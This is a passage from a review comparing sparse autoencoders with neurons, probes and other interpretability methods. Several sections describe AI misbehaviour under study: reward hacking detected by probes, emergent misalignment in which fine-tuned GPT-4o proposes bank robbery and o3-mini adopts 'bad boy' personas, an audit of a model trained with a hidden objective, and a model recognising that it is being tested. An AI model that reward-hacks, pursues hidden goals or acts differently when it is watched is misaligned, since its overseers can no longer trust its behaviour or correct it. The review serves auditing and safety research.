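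This method does what McGrath asked for, since it needs no labels and its descriptions can include things nobody thought to look for. As with SAEs, though, the training does not directly reward descriptions that are readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods.

Goodfire's choice of tools has also changed. Its *understanding and steering llama 3* described an SAE that the company had trained on Llama-3-8B. Of the several datasets Goodfire tried, real chat conversations produced the most effective features for chat applications. The DeepMind team later found, similarly, that chat data improved its probes. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, presents SAEs as a breakthrough in resolving superposition.

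By contrast, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports on probes the company built to detect reward hacking in real time. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. McGrath was a senior author. The work is consistent with his earlier position, since he had valued unsupervised methods for finding unknown behaviours and reward hacking is a known one. It also matches the DeepMind team's advice to try probes first when the target is known.

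### A return to neurons

In the latest response to DeepMind's decision, researchers argue that the field may not have needed SAEs for much of this work. SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In these newer studies, a "neuron" is a hidden unit in an MLP. For each token, it computes one number, multiplies a fixed direction by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. An SAE latent works similarly, but a neuron is already part of the model and needs no extra training.

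Arora and Wu, who had also led the work on AxBench, and their colleagues compared neurons with SAEs directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and used this finding to trace circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a behaviour. Equal sparsity means that researchers don't have to examine more units if they use neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron is as easy to understand as a latent.

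In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire. Cammarata had helped to find the first well-known example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that interpretation was mistaken, because no later part of the model reads that combination of neurons. He also retrained the image model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its design. In the last layer, 99 to 100% of the new model's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

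Cammarata studied neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that in roughly 90% of these cases the neuron has one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that in about another 7% it has two related jobs. One neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". That phrase does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the end result might call these uses unrelated. The percentages come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against relying on their exact values.

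The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including McGrath and Cammarata, published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those parts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy contrast because random text will seldom resemble what a neuron responds to.

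They also tested whether a description captures what a neuron does in the model. They switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.

The main results of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues weaken the original reason for using SAEs. But they don't show that neurons are better than SAEs, because they concern only neurons and no SAE was tested on the same measures.

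inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the first of these measurements holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models and asked what share of its neurons each must keep on a token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Both figures are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Larger models also have far more neurons, so the number needed per token was about 20 times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Someone who wants to read everything that matters for one token would have more to read in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear.

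Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), returns to the field's original aims, including explaining harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations and predicting it in future models. Testing a description on ordinary text does not show whether it can do either. The DeepMind team's sparse probes had also looked nearly perfect until the data changed.

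*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arad and colleagues had found the same difference between what activates an SAE latent and what it adds to the output, so the issue affects both methods.

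Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool that estimates how a change at a middle layer would affect what the model goes on to write. It averages this effect over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) found that some positions add a lot of noise to the average. They improved the tool by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

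Of this work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is closest to the DeepMind team's test because it compares methods on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and effects, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons seem to have the same disadvantage as SAE latents when labels are available, but they don't require training a dictionary.

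Even if neurons are readable, they may not replace SAEs everywhere. Linda Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She reasons that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition in both places would cause too much interference. If she is right, the new results on neurons reveal little about the residual stream, where the DeepMind team trained its probes for harmful requests.

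## Are SAEs better than simple tools at finding things nobody was looking for?

SAEs have beaten simpler tools at one kind of discovery: suggesting which properties of the texts in a large collection predict an outcome such as clicks or star ratings. Researchers have also used SAEs to find unexpected things inside language models, but they rarely tried a simple method on the same problem. In the two best-known cases where someone did, the simple method worked well too.

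Discovery is a different test from the earlier ones because the researcher has no concept to train a probe on. A probe for harmful requests won't reveal that a model also distinguishes familiar films from unfamiliar ones. An SAE supplies thousands or millions of candidate concepts, and the researcher then has to work out which of them matter.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) use this difference to defend SAEs in *Position*. They argue that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. In classification, steering and unlearning, the researcher starts with a concept, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs. In discovery, the researcher is looking for the concept, for example by asking what makes people click on a headline. The answer may be surprise, which is a familiar idea but counts as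 unknown here because the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand.

They also explain why a flawed latent does less harm in discovery. If a latent for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, a classifier built on it misses them too. But a researcher who wants to know whether surprise attracts clicks needs the latent only as a source of the idea. A language model can then label every headline for surprise, and the researcher can use those labels to test the idea without the latent. This check catches false suggestions, but it doesn't reveal concepts that were never suggested because the SAE has no latent for them.

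The division fits most of the evidence. All four failures that the DeepMind team cited involved a concept named in advance. But Benchify knew that it wanted to avoid regular expressions, and SAE latents still helped it more than supervised probes did. And when latents exposed dataset faults that nobody had been looking for, logistic regression exposed the same ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts, and that some people think the most important problems involve known concepts.

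A bigger problem for the argument is that the failures and the successes were not tested equally hard, since the failures come from experiments built around strong baselines. Peng and colleagues describe two successes at length. The first is their own work on hypotheses about text, which does include baselines. The second is Anthropic's research on attribution graphs, which found that Claude plans its rhymes. After Claude wrote a line that ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line, was already active. Anthropic confirmed this by intervening on the model, but Peng and colleagues don't mention anyone trying a simpler method on the same question. Their argument explains why SAEs do worse than simpler methods on known concepts, but researchers still have to compare SAEs with other methods of discovery to show that they do better there.

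### Hypotheses about headlines, reviews and speeches

The same five researchers had made such a comparison a few months earlier. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with texts that each have an outcome attached, such as headlines and their click rates. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on embeddings of the texts. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,536 of them here) with which a separate model summarises a whole text.
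2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty just strong enough to leave 20 latents in use.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts on which a latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them. The answer becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about being shocked get more clicks.

Bad descriptions could spoil the last step, as they spoiled much of the SAE's detection score in AxBench. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let S be the size of the difference in average outcome between texts that have some property and texts that don't, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. Then

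S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ, where δ = (1 − a) / b

The quantity a measures how well the description matches the latent. It is the smaller of two shares, the share of texts activating the latent that fit the description and the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent. The quantity b is the smaller of the share of texts that don't activate the latent and the share that don't fit the description.

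Suppose S is 0.30 for a latent, and both the latent and its description are absent from 90% of texts. If a is 0.9, δ is about 0.11, so S for the description must be at least 0.19. If a is only 0.5, δ is 0.56 and the guarantee is useless. The researchers also saw this effect in practice when they had GPT-4o write ten descriptions for each of 20 latents from restaurant reviews. The best-matching descriptions together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the worst-matching ones explained 61%.

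They compared their method with three others:

- *BERTopic* sorts the embeddings into clusters, and a language model names each cluster.
- *HypoGeniC* shows a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses and revises them after wrong predictions.
- *NLParam* trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units.

Each method proposed 20 hypotheses about each of three datasets: pairs of headlines for the same article from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches by Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. A language model then marked new texts for every hypothesis. The researchers counted the hypotheses that still predicted the outcome when they took the other 19 into account:

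| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

This is a clear win for the SAE, although the counts somewhat overstate its advantage because several of its hypotheses about reviews are variations on rude staff. Its lead was smaller when the researchers used all 20 hypotheses together to predict the outcome. On the speeches, its AUROC was 0.70, against 0.68 for HypoGeniC. On the reviews, HypoGeniC did slightly better, though some of its hypotheses nearly restate the rating, such as that the customer was disappointed with the experience. BERTopic, the simplest of the three, came close on tests in which the researchers knew the right topics, with F1 scores 0.02 to 0.10 below the SAE's. The language models in the baselines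 date from 2024, and a current model that can read far more text at once might suggest better hypotheses.

The SAE also found things that specialists had missed. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that mark a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE raised this to 0.74.

In all of this work, the SAE describes a collection of texts rather than the inside of a language model under study, so its success is little evidence that SAEs reveal how a model works. But the texts can be a model's own answers. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Nanda, used SAEs to generate hypotheses about how different models' answers differ. One was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or detail more often than GPT-5 does, by 45.6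 points. Others were only about formatting, such as the use of backticks around code. According to *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an SAE comes with a large stock of possible hypotheses, while having a language model read the data instead is hard to scale.

Researchers were still extending the method in 2026. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* changes the second step so that researchers can account for other factors when they select latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* looks for signs that an AI wrote a text and reports that the signs it found make strong classifiers.

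### Names that a model does not recognise

The DeepMind team has named some discoveries inside models that it credits to SAEs. One is that a model represents whether it knows anything about a person or thing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent and each of the four types, they computed

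score = share of unknown names on which the latent is active − share of known names on which it is active

They then chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A latent that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth would rank below one that scores 0.5 on all four. The chosen latent was active on "Michael Joordan", on the film "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". They chose a latent for known names in the same way.

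Both latents affected what the model did. When the researchers turned up the "unknown" latent in the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions. Turning up the "known" latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. In an older Gemma chat model, the researchers also found a latent that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

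The strongest comparison in these experiments was with random latents, which shows that the chosen latents are special but not that anyone needed an SAE to find them. Ferrando and colleagues had already sorted the names into known and unknown, so they could have used those labels to train a linear probe or compute a difference-in-means direction, but their main results include neither. The SAE's contribution may have been that they got the idea from it, which is hard to test afterwards.

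### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

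They used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations. First they ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. Then they steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that made it misbehave most without making it incoherent. Turning those ten down made the misaligned models behave better.

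The latent with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it imitate them more, including in their other behaviour. Few people would have thought to train a probe for sarcasm, so this is the kind of finding Peng and colleagues have in mind.

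The top latent might also serve as an early warning. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The OpenAI researchers write that they made progress faster with the SAE than with simpler ways of finding directions, but this is their impression, not a measured comparison. One obvious simpler way would have been to subtract the average activation before fine-tuning from the average after it, then look for texts whose activations point in the same direction. Reading a model's written reasoning is even simpler, and it provided a similar clue. When the researchers trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, to give bad advice, it sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" or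 "AntiGPT". That would have suggested the persona explanation without any interpretability tools, although GPT-4o writes no such reasoning.

The case was also fairly easy, because the researchers already knew about the misbehaviour and could measure it with a set of prompts, and the fine-tuning was short enough that the change was probably one of the largest inside the model. They tested how much the result depended on the prompts by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three of the sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor who read 100 descriptions might have noticed them, but the researchers had no way to check which latents caused bad behaviour without knowing what behaviour to look for.

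The finding has held up on other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning and again found latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with a single latent made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

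### Searching for a hidden objective

A real audit is harder because the auditors do not know what the problem is. In March 2025, Anthropic published an auditing game that imitates this situation. Teams tried to find the hidden objective of a specially trained model. The DeepMind team later listed the game among the successes of SAEs.

Semantic search of the training data turned out to be a good baseline. It compares the embedding of an auditor's question with those of the training documents and returns the closest matches. An auditor can read these documents directly, without needing latents or their descriptions. Marks, who worked on the game, took this to mean that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

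Semantic search needs a question, so it works best when an auditor already suspects something. SAE latents can suggest a suspicion, but an auditor can't read millions of them and still has to choose which prompts to run and which active latents to examine. The game is therefore good evidence that SAEs can help in an audit, but weaker evidence that they are necessary.

Anthropic has since used SAE latents in a pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to steer the model away from recognising tests, but a direction derived from one pair of sentences worked about as well. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used autoencoders that write explanations.

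### Professors, nurses and gendered words

Another well-known success is SHIFT, Marks's method for repairing a classifier by removing latents. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on biographies of male professors and female nurses from the Bias in Bios collection. Their classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and they removed 55 latents.

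*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* later tried a much simpler repair, which was to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies and train a new classifier. These are the accuracies on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

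| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words, layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |
| Deleting gendered words, layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT worked as intended and performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Word deletion, the strongest simple baseline, matched SHIFT at layer 1 but was less accurate at layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used. Someone with only the biased data could not easily tell which layer was better, because on that data a classifier that still relies on gender looks just as good as one that doesn't.

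Much of SHIFT's success also came from latents for individual words. Ten of the 55 latents belonged to the SAE for the model's embedding layer, which represents each token before the model has processed its context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. So SHIFT may have worked here largely by effectively deleting gendered words, and it could fail in the same situations as word deletion.

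Deleting gendered words doesn't require examples labelled by gender either, so SHIFT has no advantage there on this task. The original paper also claimed that the user need not know the unwanted signal in advance. SHIFT keeps this advantage, because nobody can list gendered words without first suspecting that gender is the problem. However, Marks has since said he isn't sure interpretability is useful for discovering unwanted correlations.

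The best remaining argument for SHIFT is that it could work on signals that no list of words can capture, such as a model's tendency to tell people what they already believe. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* accepts this argument and attributes the problem to the dataset, not the method. It reports that later studies found promising results on harder data, though in settings that were still fairly artificial.

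Researchers have kept using the easy dataset. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a new way to find the relevant latents and tested it on Bias in Bios. The new method matched SHIFT and sometimes did slightly better. The study also compared it with a concept bottleneck and a plain linear classifier on the latents, but not with word deletion.

### What each method needs

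The methods differ a great deal in what an auditor must have before starting:

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Permission to send it prompts |
| SAE on embeddings of the model's answers | A large number of answers |
| Semantic search | The training data |
| SAE on the model's activations | The model's weights and a trained SAE |
| Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning | Both versions of the model and a trained SAE |

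SAEs trained on embeddings take little compute. For the speeches in Congress, Movva and colleagues trained the SAE and generated the hypotheses in 18 minutes on a single graphics processor. Their SAEs had at most a few thousand latents because each one only had to cover one subject. Such an SAE can also be used to study closed models, as in the comparison of Grok-4 with GPT-5.

SAEs on activations cost far more, and outsiders can use them only on open models, so only OpenAI could have traced the personas in GPT-4o. It trained its SAE once and applied it to models fine-tuned on nine kinds of bad data. But a company that owns a model also has the training data and can question the model as much as it likes, so it can try all the cheaper methods first.
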